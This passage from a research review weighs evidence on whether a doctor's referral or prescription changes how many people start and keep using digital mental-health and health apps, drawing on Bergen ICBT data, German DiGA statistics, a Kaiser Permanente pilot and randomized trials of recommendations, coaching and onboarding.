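The two groups in Bergen had similar symptoms and had been ill for about ten years on average. However, *A pre-treatment comparison of referral pathways to guided ICBT* (Bjarke, Knapstad and colleagues, 2026) found that 58% of self-referred patients had a university-level education, compared with 34% of GP-referred patients. The self-referred patients were also more likely to have a job (about 70%, compared with 54%) and reported slightly more social support.

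Self-referral doesn't always favor the privileged. In Newham, 22% of self-referred patients were Black, compared with 16% of those referred by a GP. Who self-refers seems to depend on the service and on how people hear about it.

A more basic problem is that only 23% of the GP-referred patients in Bergen said they had learned about eCoping from their GP, about the same share as among self-referred patients (22.5%). Most of the GP-referred patients, 57%, had heard of it at an outpatient clinic. The researchers counted patients as GP-referred even if their GP had referred them to an ordinary mental-health clinic, whose staff then redirected them to the online program.

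The Bergen study therefore compares two administrative routes, and both groups included people with and without a doctor's recommendation. A patient who asked for a therapist and got a website may have felt that the clinic was passing them on rather than recommending the program. The groups in the Australian comparison overlap in a similar way, but to a lesser extent, since about 17% of MindSpot's patients say a health professional told them about it.

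The GPs in Bergen may also have been unconvincing. The clinic gave them test accounts for the program, but none of them logged in. Bjarke and colleagues suggest that doctors' doubts about online therapy can pass to patients. After the first module, GP-referred patients rated the treatment's credibility at 7.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.5 for self-referred patients.

### How much the differences between patients explain

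In their 2026 analysis of outcomes, Bjarke and colleagues adjusted for education, employment, credibility and several other characteristics. On the same 100-point scale, the self-referred patients' advantage at the end of treatment fell from 5.9 points in the earlier analysis to 2.8.

Credibility and employment can account for most of that fall. Each extra point of credibility was associated with 3.2 more points of improvement, so a 0.4-point gap in credibility corresponds to about 1.3 points of improvement. Having a job was associated with 6.4 more points, so a gap of 16 percentage points in employment corresponds to about 1.0 point. The groups also differed greatly in education, but education had no clear link with improvement by the end of treatment.

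However, adjusting for credibility may remove too much of the difference, because a lukewarm referral may have made the treatment seem less credible. The remaining 2.8 points could reflect the stronger motivation that self-determination theory predicts for people who choose for themselves. Nobody measured motivation, so the 2.8 points could equally reflect other differences between the patients.

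Education may still affect how much of a program people finish. Österman, Axelsson and colleagues studied 447 people in Stockholm who had referred themselves for guided treatment of health anxiety (*Effectiveness and prediction of treatment adherence to guided internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy*, 2024). About 65% completed at least half of the 12 modules. People with post-secondary education had 1.72 times the odds of doing so. If the same relationship held in Bergen, the difference in education alone would put the self-referred patients about three percentage points ahead.

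Two other traits that predicted completion in Stockholm, earlier psychological therapy and older age, could favor people with a prescription. People without earlier therapy had about half the odds of completing six modules. Each additional year of age multiplied the odds by 1.03, and Williams and colleagues found the same figure among patients whose prescriber supervised them. A ten-year age gap, like the one in the German figures, would multiply the odds by 1.34, enough to raise completion from 33% to 40% even if a prescription had no effect. But age made no difference among the Australian patients with a specialist supervisor, so good supervision may keep younger people going who would otherwise have left.

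### How guidance and self-selection can produce both patterns

It is possible to get a large advantage for prescribed users in one study and a small disadvantage in another without any effect of the recommendation itself. Suppose there are two kinds of patients, determined and hesitant, and that they finish a program at these invented rates:

| | Working alone | With a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Determined | 50% | 60% |
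| Hesitant | 16% | 40% |

Suppose also that half of the people who choose the program themselves are determined, but only 30% of those whom a doctor sends. The completion rates are then:

Self-chosen, alone: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 16 = 33%

Referred, with a therapist: 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46%

Self-chosen, with a therapist: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50%

Completion is 13 points higher among referred patients with a therapist than among people who chose the program themselves and had no therapist, about the difference Newby and colleagues found. Among people with a therapist, completion is four points higher for those who chose the program themselves. The therapist therefore raises completion by 17 points in the self-chosen group. The 13-point difference understates the effect of guidance because the referred patients were less determined to begin with.

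Real data show a similar change. Three of the studies report how many people in each group answered a questionnaire at the end of treatment, a crude but comparable sign that they were still taking part. The Bergen figures count patients with symptom scores from both before and after treatment.

| Program | Referred | Self-chosen | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerva | 23% | 15% | +8 (6 to 10) |
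| PORTS and MindSpot | 59% | 62% | −3 (−9 to 3) |
| Bergen | 59% | 65% | −5 (−15 to 4) |

Referred users had no advantage in the two comparisons where mental-health professionals delivered the course to both groups. Response rates in those programs were also far higher in both groups. These results fit the idea that human guidance accounts for much of the higher completion among prescribed users, but they don't prove it, because Nerva's customers differ from psychiatric patients in many ways and a clinic is better able than an app to get questionnaires back.

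The invented example can't reproduce the Nerva result. If nobody had a therapist, the example's referred patients would finish less often than the others (26% against 33%), whereas Nerva's referred users finished more often. They may have been more determined than the other users. To explain the gap with the example's completion rates, about 62% of the referred users would have to be determined, compared with 25% of the others. That difference is large, but people who have seen a doctor about a bowel complaint may well be much more motivated than people who tapped on an advertisement. Age could explain only a small part of the gap. At 1.03 per year, the referred users would have to be about 20 years older on average to explain all of it.

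The other possibilities are that clinicians followed up on their advice, or that the advice itself made people persist. Neither would contradict the results from Bergen. When a therapist writes every week and texts patients who go silent, a GP's earlier opinion may add little. The same opinion could matter more to someone using an app alone. Comparing people who all receive a lot of guidance therefore shows that a referral adds little to a therapist's attention. To learn what a referral adds to an app without a therapist, researchers would have to compare people who receive no guidance, and the only comparison here that comes close is a company's unadjusted analysis.

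These comparisons also miss most of a recommendation's effect on uptake, because they include only people who had already started or were about to. In a Danish study of health anxiety described by Bjarke and colleagues, several GP-referred patients did not attend the diagnostic interview and so dropped out of the comparison. Other patients might never have found treatment without a doctor. PORTS reached more men, more unemployed people and more residents of poor areas than MindSpot did. But almost a third of MindSpot's self-referred patients had never spoken to a health professional about their mental health, and a service that required a referral would probably have missed many of them.

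## How long prescribed apps are used in national and clinic records

German health insurers' records include people who never start using a prescribed app, whom most comparisons by referral route leave out. Insurers can count these people because they issue a code for every app they pay for and learn when the patient enters it. Their figures cover about 1.9 million codes up to the end of 2025. Insurers can't tell whether the patient opens the app again after entering the code.

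### Two routes to the same app

A DiGA (from the German for "digital health application") is a health app on an official list kept by BfArM, Germany's regulator for drugs and medical devices. Statutory insurers pay for every app on the list. A doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe one, or patients can apply directly to their insurer and show that they have the condition it treats. According to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory insurers, 87% of activated apps came through a prescription and 13% through an insurer's approval.

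Patients on both routes get the same app free, but comparing their use doesn't isolate the effect of a clinician's endorsement, because many people on the second route also have a doctor's backing. Applicants need medical documents, and some app makers work with telemedicine platforms where patients fill in a short questionnaire, talk by video to a doctor they don't know and get a certificate for the insurer.

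Some prescriptions start with the patient. Dahlhausen, Zinner and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 makers and distributors of prescribed apps for *There's an app for that, but nobody's using it*. One said online advertising worked well because patients took a page of answers to common questions to their doctor and got a prescription.

The mix of routes also differs between apps. In 2025, insurers' approvals made up 28% of activations for Endo-App, which treats endometriosis, but only 3% for Vivira, which treats back pain. A fair comparison of the routes would therefore need to compare users of the same app.

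### From prescription to activation

The maker can bill the insurer only after the patient enters the code. In 2025, patients typically took two working days to send in the prescription, insurers took one to issue the code, and patients took four to enter it.

By the end of 2025, patients had entered 82% of the codes, for a total of 1.56 million activations. Almost 700,000 of these came in 2025, 63% more than the year before. The share has changed little as the numbers have grown. It was 78% for the first 50,100 prescriptions and approvals, according to Dahlhausen and colleagues.

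The share of prescriptions that lead to an activation is probably lower than the insurers' 82%, because patients who never send their prescription to an insurer never get a code. *DiGA-Report 2025*, which Meskendahl and Bachmann wrote for the app makers' association, puts the share at 50 to 70% for paper prescriptions. Both figures could be right if the insurers counted codes and the makers counted prescriptions. In that case, between 61% (0.50/0.82) and 85% (0.70/0.82) of prescriptions reached an insurer.

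In a 2025 test of electronic prescriptions in and around Hamburg, patients needed nine steps to activate an app instead of the usual four, and they redeemed only 15 of 119 prescriptions fully digitally. Doctors still recommended the apps and insurers still paid for them, which suggests that uptake depends heavily on convenience. Some of the other patients may have used paper instead, so not all of the other 104 prescriptions were necessarily lost.

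Official approval doesn't determine how many people take up an app either. Oviva Direkt and zanadio both treat obesity, have a permanent place on the list and are free to patients, but in 2025 patients activated Oviva Direkt 307,000 times and zanadio 25,000 times. The listing and the price can't explain that twelvefold gap. GKV-Spitzenverband blames marketing and prescription services for the unusual growth of a few apps, but Oviva Direkt could also be better, or doctors could prefer it.

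### Why a missing renewal is not a dropout

A patient who wants to continue after the usual 90 days needs a follow-up prescription, and 17% of users have received at least one. The other 83% did not necessarily give up.

An insurer's accounts would show the same record for a patient who does her back exercises every day for 90 days and recovers as for one who enters the code, watches one video and deletes the app. Both would appear as one paid code without a renewal. Some apps, such as Meine Tinnitus App, have also come with a one-time license, so their users did not need another code.

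Other patients may want to continue but never get the second prescription. In *Support Strategies to Enhance Adherence to a Prescription Digital Therapeutic*, Dieter, Haschke and colleagues studied a German app for erectile dysfunction and asked men after 12 weeks whether they wanted to continue. In the group that had received no reminders, 38% said yes. In another group, where staff had phoned men who stopped using the app, 49% said yes, but the share who actually continued was no higher. Dieter and colleagues suspect that obstacles in the system keep willing patients from continuing.

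The timing of the count could also lower the renewal rate. Patients who activated their first code in the last 90 days of 2025 had almost no chance to renew by the end of the year. Since 45% of all activations were in 2025, this group could be large. Unless the insurers left these patients out, the share who eventually renew will be higher than 17%.

A renewal doesn't prove use either. Some makers remind patients to renew and help them get the prescription, and GKV-Spitzenverband doubts that patients always renew out of medical need. The insurers also pass on only totals that aren't linked to individuals, so a patient who switches apps looks like two people, one who stopped the first app and another who started the second.

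### Records of actual use

To find out how much patients use a DiGA, researchers have to ask them or obtain the maker's logs. The DiGAReal registry uses patients' answers. *Real-world-evidence of digital health applications (DiGAs) in rheumatology* (Albrecht, Taubmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that 191 patients with a prescription from a rheumatologist joined the registry, and 127 answered again after three months. Of these, 114 said they had used the app. About 66% reported weekly use, but only 15% had completed the whole program.

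These figures are uncertain because 64 patients didn't answer. If the 66% refers to the 114 users, about 75 people used their app weekly. Weekly users would then make up 39% of everyone who joined if none of the 64 used their app weekly, and 73% if all of them did.

Dieter and colleagues measured use of Kranus Edera, the app for erectile dysfunction, from its maker's logs rather than patients' memories. They counted a week as active if a man completed at least one session. The 470 men averaged 6.3 active weeks out of 12, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If every number of weeks from 0 to 12 had been equally common, the standard deviation would have been only 3.7, so many men must have used the app in almost every week or in hardly any.

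Meskendahl and Bachmann cite more favorable results from a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, in which 75% of patients in 2025 used their app until the end of the prescription period, up from 58% in 2023. This could be consistent with the 15% completion rate in DiGAReal, because a patient who still opens an app in the twelfth week may have skipped most of its content.

None of these sources compares use between the two routes, prescription and insurer approval. GKV-Spitzenverband has data on the route but not on use. DiGAReal includes only patients with prescriptions. Dieter and colleagues had no access to prescription records, although about 14% of Kranus Edera's activations nationwide have come through insurers' approvals. Meskendahl and Bachmann report the Deloitte figures without splitting them by route.

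More data should follow, because from April 2027 makers must send BfArM figures on how long and how often patients use their apps. Meskendahl and Bachmann object that usage statistics mean little unless they are related to the app's purpose. They have a point, since a short program may require only a few sessions. That is a reason to publish the intended amount of use as well, and a breakdown by route would make the figures far more useful for judging endorsement.

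The app makers interviewed by Dahlhausen and colleagues thought office-based doctors could do a lot to improve adherence. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave these doctors' potential a median rating of 10, compared with 4 for hospital doctors and 3 for those on telemedicine platforms. One maker described doctors as potentially "an institutionalized guilty conscience", which is close to Mohr and colleagues' idea of accountability. These are opinions from people who need doctors to prescribe their products. The interviews also suggest that doctors seldom monitor patients' use, and Meskendahl and Bachmann report that doctors can charge a follow-up fee, about €8, for only a few apps. A typical DiGA prescription may therefore give patients free access but little supervision.

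### Approval before proof

The German health ministry describes evidence of benefit as a condition for listing an app, but for most apps the final proof can come later. BfArM can provisionally list an app in one of the lower risk classes if its maker has plausible early evidence. Doctors can then prescribe the app, and insurers must pay for it, while the maker tries to prove the benefit.

Of the 74 apps that BfArM had listed by the end of 2025, only 14 had proof of benefit when first listed. The other 60 started on trial. BfArM later made 34 of these permanent and removed 16, while 10 were still on trial. GKV-Spitzenverband says the 16 could not demonstrate a benefit, which does not prove that they had none.

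The trial should normally last 12 months but has lasted 20 on average. The longest trial was for sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine. BfArM removed it from the list after two years because it saw no proof of benefit, but a court ordered it back, and it stayed until another court decision in January 2026. Some makers have advertised "clinically confirmed" effectiveness while their apps were still on trial.

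Patients activated two of the 16 removed apps, M-sense Migräne and orthopy, about 24,000 times in total. Orthopy, for knee injuries, averaged 14 activations a day while it was on the list, the same as Kaia Rückenschmerzen, a back-pain app that had proof from the start. About 95% of activations of both apps came by prescription. The two apps treat different conditions, and a single pair can't establish a pattern, but it shows that an app without proof can attract as many patients as one with proof when both have the same official approval.

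Meskendahl and Bachmann see the same record as a success. They leave out the apps still in their trial period and count 34 of the 50 that finished it, or 68%, as having earned a permanent place. They also say that every permanently listed app has at least one randomized trial behind it, and that most makers submitted results from a randomized trial even for a provisional listing. Apps that entered without proof therefore often had some evidence already.

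The quality of the trials is also disputed. In a foreword to Meskendahl and Bachmann's report, BfArM's president, Karl Broich, cites a systematic review of 23 studies that found large differences in how the studies were designed and advised caution about bias. In most DiGA trials, participants know whether they have the app and rate their own symptoms. Meskendahl and Bachmann respond that a convincing fake app is nearly impossible to build, because patients would see through a very simple one and a more elaborate one might itself help them.

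That explains the weakness in the trials but doesn't remove it. Patients may report feeling better because they expect an officially approved app to help. Part of a DiGA's measured quality could then be an effect of its endorsement.

Provisional listing is useful for research on endorsement because it can yield endorsed tools of doubtful quality, which are normally hard to find. Germany has produced at least 16 candidates. If their makers released usage logs, researchers could check whether patients abandoned these apps sooner than the ones that later passed.

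### The Kaiser Permanente pilot

In *Prescription Digital Therapeutics for Substance Use Disorder in Primary Care*, Mogk, Idu and colleagues (2024) followed a much smaller group of patients after they activated their apps, in a pilot at two Seattle clinics run by the health system Kaiser Permanente. From early 2021, mental health specialists there could offer reSET, an app for drug problems, or reSET-O, a version for people taking the medicine buprenorphine for opioid addiction. Both are prescription digital therapeutics, meaning treatment software that clinicians prescribe. They teach cognitive behavioral skills in 31 core modules over about 12 weeks and reward patients with gift cards for completing modules and passing drug tests.

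Mogk and colleagues identified 1,552 eligible patients at the clinics from routine drug screening. Clinicians prescribed an app to 14 of them, or 0.9%. This rate is little evidence of whether patients wanted the apps, because the screening picked up anyone who used cannabis daily or had taken another drug in the past year, and many of them may not have needed treatment.

Most of the obstacles arose before a patient could decide. The clinics' web browsers couldn't open the maker's website at first, and the record system failed to send prescriptions to a doctor for approval. After programmers fixed this, clinicians wrote 13 prescriptions in six weeks, then only five in the next 13 weeks. By then, the specialists were covering several other clinics and seeing unusually many suicidal patients. All of the first specialists to be trained left during the pilot.

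Four patients from outside the eligible group also got a prescription, which brings the total to 18. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Patients | Share of those prescribed |
|---|---|---|
| Received a prescription | 18 | 100% |
| Activated the app | 10 | 56% |
| Completed at least one module | 8 | 44% |
| Completed four modules in at least one week | 4 | 22% |
| Completed all 31 modules | 2 | 11% |

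The maker recommended four modules a week, but patients who used the app averaged one. Only one patient kept up both the recommended pace and monthly appointments, and did so for 10 weeks. Such small numbers allow only rough conclusions. The 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 78% for activation and about 1% to 35% for completing all modules.

The results show that a prescription, even with gift cards attached, doesn't guarantee that patients start. They can't show whether the prescription helped, because nobody in the pilot had the same app without a prescription. Nine of 12 patients at the larger clinic activated the app, compared with one of six at the smaller one. The difference may come from the staff, the patients or chance.

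Support from a coach was available in the second half of the pilot, but a medical assistant tried to contact only four patients and spoke to two, who both declined. One was about to enter inpatient treatment, and the other didn't want more help.

The pilot prepared for DIGITS, a larger randomized trial that tests two kinds of support. In practice facilitation, specialists help clinic staff fit the apps into their work. In health coaching, an assistant contacts patients and helps them keep using the apps. All clinics receive standard training, plus one, both or neither kind of support. Since every clinic can prescribe the apps, the trial can measure what support adds to a prescription but not the effect of the prescription itself.

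### The 3.3% figure for consumer apps

Comparing the figures for prescribed apps with those for apps that users find themselves would be misleading, because they measure different things. Taylor, D'Alfonso and colleagues (2025), in *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?*, cite the same review of 93 mental-health apps as Forbes and colleagues, in which a median of 3.3% of users were still active after 30 days. People who argue for prescribing apps can contrast that with Germany's 82% activation rate or the 66% of DiGAReal patients with weekly use, which are both far higher.

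The 82% isn't comparable with the 3.3%, because it includes everyone who started, not just those still using the app a month later. The 66% may not be comparable either, depending on how the review defined continued use. If the review counted only people who opened the app on day 30 itself, it would have missed most weekly users, who have a one in seven chance of opening it on any given day. If 66% of patients used the app once a week, only about 9% would be counted on day 30.

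The two groups also go through different steps before their use is measured. Suppose 1,000 people download a free app out of curiosity and 33 of them, or 3.3%, still use it after a month. Now suppose they first have to see a doctor, write to their insurer and wait for a code. If only 200 do so, including all 33 lasting users, the share still using the app after a month rises to 16.5%, even though the same 33 people use it no more than before.

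The 3.3% is also a median across apps, which gives an obscure app the same weight as a popular one. The German totals count activations, so popular apps have more weight, and Oviva Direkt alone makes up 29% of activations. The 93 apps were for mental health and well-being, while the most common apps in DiGAReal were for managing pain.

A fair comparison would look at people with and without a prescription for the same app, start counting when each person first opens it, and apply the same definition of use after the same number of days.

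## Randomized trials of recommendation, support and design in health apps

Random assignment solves the problem that people who are prescribed an app may differ from those who find one themselves. Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different recommendations, amounts of help or apps. In nearly all of these trials, though, an institution backed the app for every participant, so the trials are better evidence on how to recommend an app than on whether a recommendation matters.

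### Advice on which app to use

In *Assessing Digital Phenotyping for App Recommendations and Sustained Engagement* (2024), Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues describe a pilot with 82 adults who had symptoms of anxiety. For a week, an app called mindLAMP collected data from their phones' sensors and from short surveys. A "digital navigator", a staff member trained to help patients with health technology, then reviewed these data with each person in the recommendation group and recommended one of four apps. The other group read standard descriptions of the same four apps and chose for themselves. The researchers asked everyone to use their app as they saw fit for four weeks.

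People who used the mood tracker How We Feel on the navigator's recommendation spent more time in it than people who chose it themselves, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.36). People who chose the meditation app UCLA Mindful themselves had almost stopped using it after the second week. Those who were recommended it used it more at first, but their use fell steeply at the end. Only 47 people finished the study, and dropout was similar in both groups.

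Dwyer and colleagues conclude that the recommendations led to higher engagement, but the groups were too small to support that conclusion. Participants who had chosen for themselves rated their own engagement slightly higher (6.4 out of 10, compared with 6.3), and these ratings barely correlated with measured screen time.

A larger trial of the same design would still not isolate the effect of endorsement, because the navigator gave people advice, personal attention and an interpretation of their own data all at once. The advice may also have matched people with apps that suited them better, in which case app quality differed as well. Dwyer and colleagues recommend that future studies have separate groups for a clinician's recommendation, a data-based recommendation, free choice and no app.

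A trial of IntelliCare, a set of 12 simple mental-health apps, had more participants and a longer follow-up. Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the Effects of Coaching and Receipt of App Recommendations*, randomly assigned 301 American adults with depression or anxiety to four groups of about 75. One group got a coach and a weekly notification recommending new apps from the set, one got only the coach, one got only the notifications, and one got neither. Software selected the recommended apps using the habits of about 100,000 earlier users. The treatment lasted eight weeks, and the researchers recorded app use for another six months.

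People with recommendations had a median of 232 app sessions during the eight weeks, compared with 202 for people without them (P = 0.04). In the first week, people without recommendations used the apps slightly more (21.5 sessions, compared with 19), but by the eighth week they had dropped to 17.5 sessions, while those with recommendations had risen to 29.

A recommendation that loses its influence as people gain experience should produce the opposite pattern. But these participants got a new recommendation every week, usually for an app they hadn't tried, so the trial can't show how long the influence of a single recommendation lasts. After the eight weeks, 84% of participants opened an app at least once more, and half of those were still using one about three months later. By then neither the length of use nor the number of sessions differed between the four groups.

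The recommendations came from software, and the effect of a doctor's advice might have lasted longer. University researchers had also invited all four groups to use the platform and phoned each participant to explain how it worked, so every group had a university's backing for the platform as a whole. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding recommendations for people who already had an endorsed set of tools.

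### Messages and referrals

A health system can reword its invitation much more easily than it can hire navigators. Silverman, Boggs and colleagues (2023), in *Minimal Effect of Messaging on Engagement in a Digital Anxiety Intervention*, sent 1,600 anxious patients of a large health care system either a standard invitation to an online program or one of five alternatives. Overall, 19.4% clicked the link, and none of the alternatives did better than the standard message.

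If the groups were of equal size, each message went to about 267 patients, and the margin of error on the difference between any two messages is about 7 percentage points. The trial could therefore have missed a modest effect of wording. Every message included the health system's name, so the trial can't show how many patients would have clicked without it.

A hospital texted 1,526 patients who smoked or drank heavily about two apps from Britain's National Health Service, and 13.6% followed the link, according to *Novel Implementation Strategy to Electronically Screen and Signpost Patients*. The study had no comparison group, and a click comes several steps before sustained use.

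The right message can still get more people to start self-help. In *A "growth mindset of mental health" intervention*, Toh, Horberg and colleagues (2026) gave some of the 252 people in a trial of a mental-health app a short lesson presenting mental health as something people can improve. Over the next three months, these participants were more likely than a control group to start self-help on the app. The lesson concerned users' beliefs about themselves, not the merits of the app, so it is not an endorsement as defined here. The result suggests that some people stay away because they doubt that anything would help them, and praise for a particular app may not address that doubt.

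*Reach Outcomes and Costs of Different Physician Referral Strategies* (Porter, 2021) tested four ways for doctors to refer patients to a health program. Five doctors at a clinic in rural Nebraska referred overweight patients to a free 12-month weight program delivered by email, text message and an app. The doctors changed strategy every two weeks for 16 weeks, in a random order. In each strategy, they either referred patients in person during a visit or signed a letter to patients selected from the clinic's records, and staff then either phoned the patient or waited for the patient to call.

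| Strategy | Eligible patients | Referred | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, staff phoned | 190 | 54 | 27 (14%) |
| In person, patient had to call | 316 | 34 | 14 (4%) |
| Letter, staff phoned | 199 | 199 | 30 (15%) |
| Letter, patient had to call | 286 | 286 | 26 (9%) |

Across both kinds of referral, 15% of eligible patients enrolled when staff phoned and 7% when they didn't. Much of this difference may come from the doctors, who referred 28% of eligible patients in person when they knew that staff would phone, compared with 11% otherwise. Among the patients referred in person, 50% enrolled with a phone call and 41% without one. Doctors may be more willing to bring up a weight program if someone else will handle the practical steps.

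Among all eligible patients, 8% enrolled in the program during the periods when doctors referred patients in person and 12% during the periods when patients got a letter, a difference that could be chance (P = 0.10). Among only the patients who were referred, 47% of those referred in person enrolled, compared with 12% of those who got a letter. This second comparison probably overstates the effect of face-to-face advice, because the doctors raised the program with only 88 of about 506 eligible patients in the in-person periods and probably picked the ones who seemed interested.

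The trial included only five doctors, so one doctor's habits could have shifted the results considerably. Porter also had to estimate how many patients the doctors could have referred in person. All four strategies used a doctor's endorsement, so the trial can't show whether the endorsement mattered. The outcome was enrollment, not how long anyone used the program.

### Help with setting up the app

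A patient who wants to follow a doctor's advice may still fail to get the app working. In *Impact of Different Onboarding Strategies on Low Adoption and Engagement* (2026), Koller compared three ways of introducing a chronic pain app to 48 patients at Lausanne University Hospital. One group got instructions by email, another got the same email plus a three-minute video, and the third had a 30-minute meeting with a health professional, who helped them install the app, log in and enter their first data. All three groups got weekly text reminders.

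The researchers filled the groups one after another, so this was not a randomized trial. The groups were similar in age and in how many patients had depression, but they may have differed in ways nobody measured.

| Introduction | Patients | Set up the app | Still using it in week 4 | Share of those who set it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 16 | 10 (63%) | 7 (44%) | 70% |
| Email and video | 17 | 13 (76%) | 9 (53%) | 69% |
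| In person | 15 | 15 (100%) | 6 (40%) | 40% |

Personal help got everyone started but did not raise use in the fourth week. Judging by the last column, the meeting probably brought in patients who would otherwise have given up during installation and who then gave up later. The groups are so small, however, that the true rate of use after an in-person introduction could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. Koller also reports that only 13 of the 48 patients logged in at least once in each of the four weeks.

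If larger trials find the same pattern, activation rates will be a poor measure of how well an endorsement package works. A health service could raise its activation rate to 100% by installing the app during appointments and still have no more long-term users than before.

### Nudges, coaches and rewards

Automatic prompts are the cheapest kind of support. *Nudges and Prompts Increase Engagement in Self-Guided Digital Health Treatment* (van Mierlo, Rondina and Fournier, 2024) tested them on people who registered for online courses on depression and anxiety. A control group saw a plain home page, a second group also saw a tip of the day, and a third saw a tip and a to-do checklist. Users completed an average of 1.5 parts of the course in the control group, 1.8 with tips and 2.1 with both.

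These averages cover only 4,567 of the 13,224 people who registered. Most of the others never came back after registering, and the researchers removed them from the analysis. This could bias the comparison, because the home page may have influenced who came back. The remaining groups differed more than random groups of this size should. Women made up 92% of the checklist group and 82% of the control group, and the tips group had only 865 people, compared with 1,788 and 1,914 in the other two.

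Suppose that the random number generator had assigned a third of the 12,719 adults with complete records to each group, about 4,240 people, and that those who never returned completed nothing. The average number of parts completed per person assigned would then be:

Control: 1,788 × 1.5 / 4,240 = 0.63

Tips: 865 × 1.8 / 4,240 = 0.37

Tips and checklist: 1,914 × 2.11 / 4,240 = 0.95

On these assumptions, the checklist would still have an advantage, but the tips would have reduced use by driving people away. The generator may also have assigned fewer people to the tips. The checklist's advantage is less convincing because the parts counted as completed included the items on the checklist itself, such as uploading a profile picture and watching an introductory video. Van Mierlo and colleagues, whose affiliations include the company that runs the courses, advise caution in interpreting the results.

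Coaching is more expensive, and the theory of supportive accountability predicts that it will keep people using an app. The IntelliCare coaches followed a manual based on that theory. They began with a 30- to 45-minute phone call, sent two or three text messages a week, and could see on a dashboard when a participant had last used an app.

Participants with a coach tried more apps than those without, a median of 11 compared with 7, but used them about as often, with a median of 215 sessions over the eight weeks compared with 218. Mohr and colleagues suggest that a coach can persuade someone to try an app but has less influence on whether that person finds it worth keeping. They also suggest that coaching matters less when apps are easy to use, and most IntelliCare apps take under 30 seconds at a time. If so, an app's quality can partly replace support.

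The comparison may understate the effect of human support, because participants without a coach also had an introductory call of 10 to 15 minutes and got automatic reminders. Use was high in every group, which left coaches little room to increase it.

The evidence on rewards is even thinner. HealthDay's *Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy App Aids Anxiety* (2024) reports a trial in which 59 young adults with anxiety disorders used an app called Maya for six weeks under one of three incentive schemes. Engagement was similar under all three, but with about 20 people per scheme, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

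### The meta-analysis of 79 trials

Claudia Liu and colleagues pooled 79 randomized trials of apps for depression and anxiety in a 2025 meta-analysis. On average, 92.4% of participants activated their app, and 61.8% did as much work as the trial required, according to AJMC's *Addressing Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Mental Health Apps* (2025).

Uptake varied widely between trials. Liu and colleagues calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new, similar trial should fall, of 48% to 99%. The interval for adherence was narrower, from 53% to 70%, but it was based on only 21 groups of app users, compared with 56 for uptake. Psychiatric News' *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025) points out that only a quarter of the trials reported adherence. Researchers with disappointing adherence figures may have been less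 likely to publish them.

Trial participants are also volunteers who have agreed to use an app. HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025) quotes Liu and colleagues as saying uptake outside trials is as low as 2% in some countries.

About 19% of participants in the pooled trials did not complete the assessment at the end of treatment. Fewer dropped out in trials that included reminders or contact with a person. Liu and colleagues think these create a sense of accountability. But phone calls from a research assistant may get more participants to return questionnaires without increasing their use of the app.

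Random assignment took place within each trial, usually between an app and a waiting list or another treatment, but the trials themselves were not randomly assigned to include human contact. Trials with human contact may also have had bigger budgets, better apps or patients already in a clinic's care, and any of these could reduce dropout. Adherence was higher for apps with personalization (69%) and clear instructions (67%), but other differences between trials may likewise explain this.

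The IntelliCare trial did assign human support at random, and slightly more people dropped out of the coached groups than the others, mostly people who never began treatment. Mohr and colleagues infer that some people prefer to work without a coach. One trial doesn't overturn the opposite pattern across 79 trials, particularly since its uncoached participants also had a phone call, but it shows why that pattern is weak evidence that support reduces dropout.

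### Different apps with the same backing

To measure the effect of quality, a trial has to give people different apps with the same recommendation. Arean, Hallgren and colleagues (2016), in *The Use and Effectiveness of Mobile Apps for Depression*, came close in an entirely online trial. They assigned 420 people to one of two interactive apps, either Project: EVO (a brain-training game) or iPST (which teaches a problem-solving method). A third group got an app with daily health tips.

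Although all 420 people had volunteered for the trial, 58% never downloaded their app. Uptake was much lower than the 92% average in Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis, perhaps because nobody met the participants in person.

The review *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Depression* reports that 42 people (20.1%) still used Project: EVO by the final week and 40 (19.0%) still used iPST. The difference of 1.1 percentage points has a 95% interval from about −6 to 9. About the same share of people kept using each app, even though the apps are very different and the researchers asked for six sessions a week of Project: EVO, a game, and as many as possible of iPST.

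Nobody had established that one of the apps was better, so this result doesn't show that quality has no effect. In a much smaller study in the same review, 50% of the 22 people given an app called ¡Apívate! still used it in the final week, compared with 33% of those given iCouch CBT. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. A proper test would need two apps that differ clearly in accuracy, benefit or ease of use, but most ethics committees would hesitate to let researchers give patients an app known to be poor.

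### Choice experiments

Researchers can avoid that difficulty by asking about imaginary apps. In a discrete choice experiment, people read descriptions of products whose features vary systematically and say which they would choose. The researchers then calculate how much each feature influenced their decisions.

Xie and Or (2023), in *Consumers' Preferences for Purchasing mHealth Apps*, varied both the quality of health apps and a professional's opinion of them. They described 18 imaginary apps to 593 adults in Hong Kong and asked whether they would buy each one. The apps differed in seven features, including price, how useful they seemed, and whether a trusted health professional was neutral, moderately supportive or very supportive about them.

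The results are coefficients on the logarithm of the odds of buying. Making an app very useful instead of slightly useful added 0.979, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Making the professional very supportive instead of neutral added 0.324, which multiplies them by 1.4. Subtracting the effect of quality from that of endorsement, as in the two-by-two design, gives

0.324 − 0.979 = −0.655

In this experiment, quality mattered more than endorsement. The odds of buying the very useful app when the professional was neutral were 1.9 (e^0.655) times the odds of buying the slightly useful app when the professional was very supportive.

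Price mattered more than professional support or usefulness. Raising it from HK$10 to HK$50 lowered the coefficient by 1.064. If each extra dollar in that range has the same effect, strong professional support offsets about HK$12 (US$1.55) of extra cost, and high usefulness about HK$37 (US$4.70). A prescription that makes an expensive app free could therefore influence people more through the price than through the doctor's opinion.

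The professional's opinion mattered mainly to younger people. Strong support had a coefficient of 0.525 among people aged 45 or under and 0.117 among older people, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Many patients who are prescribed apps are over 45.

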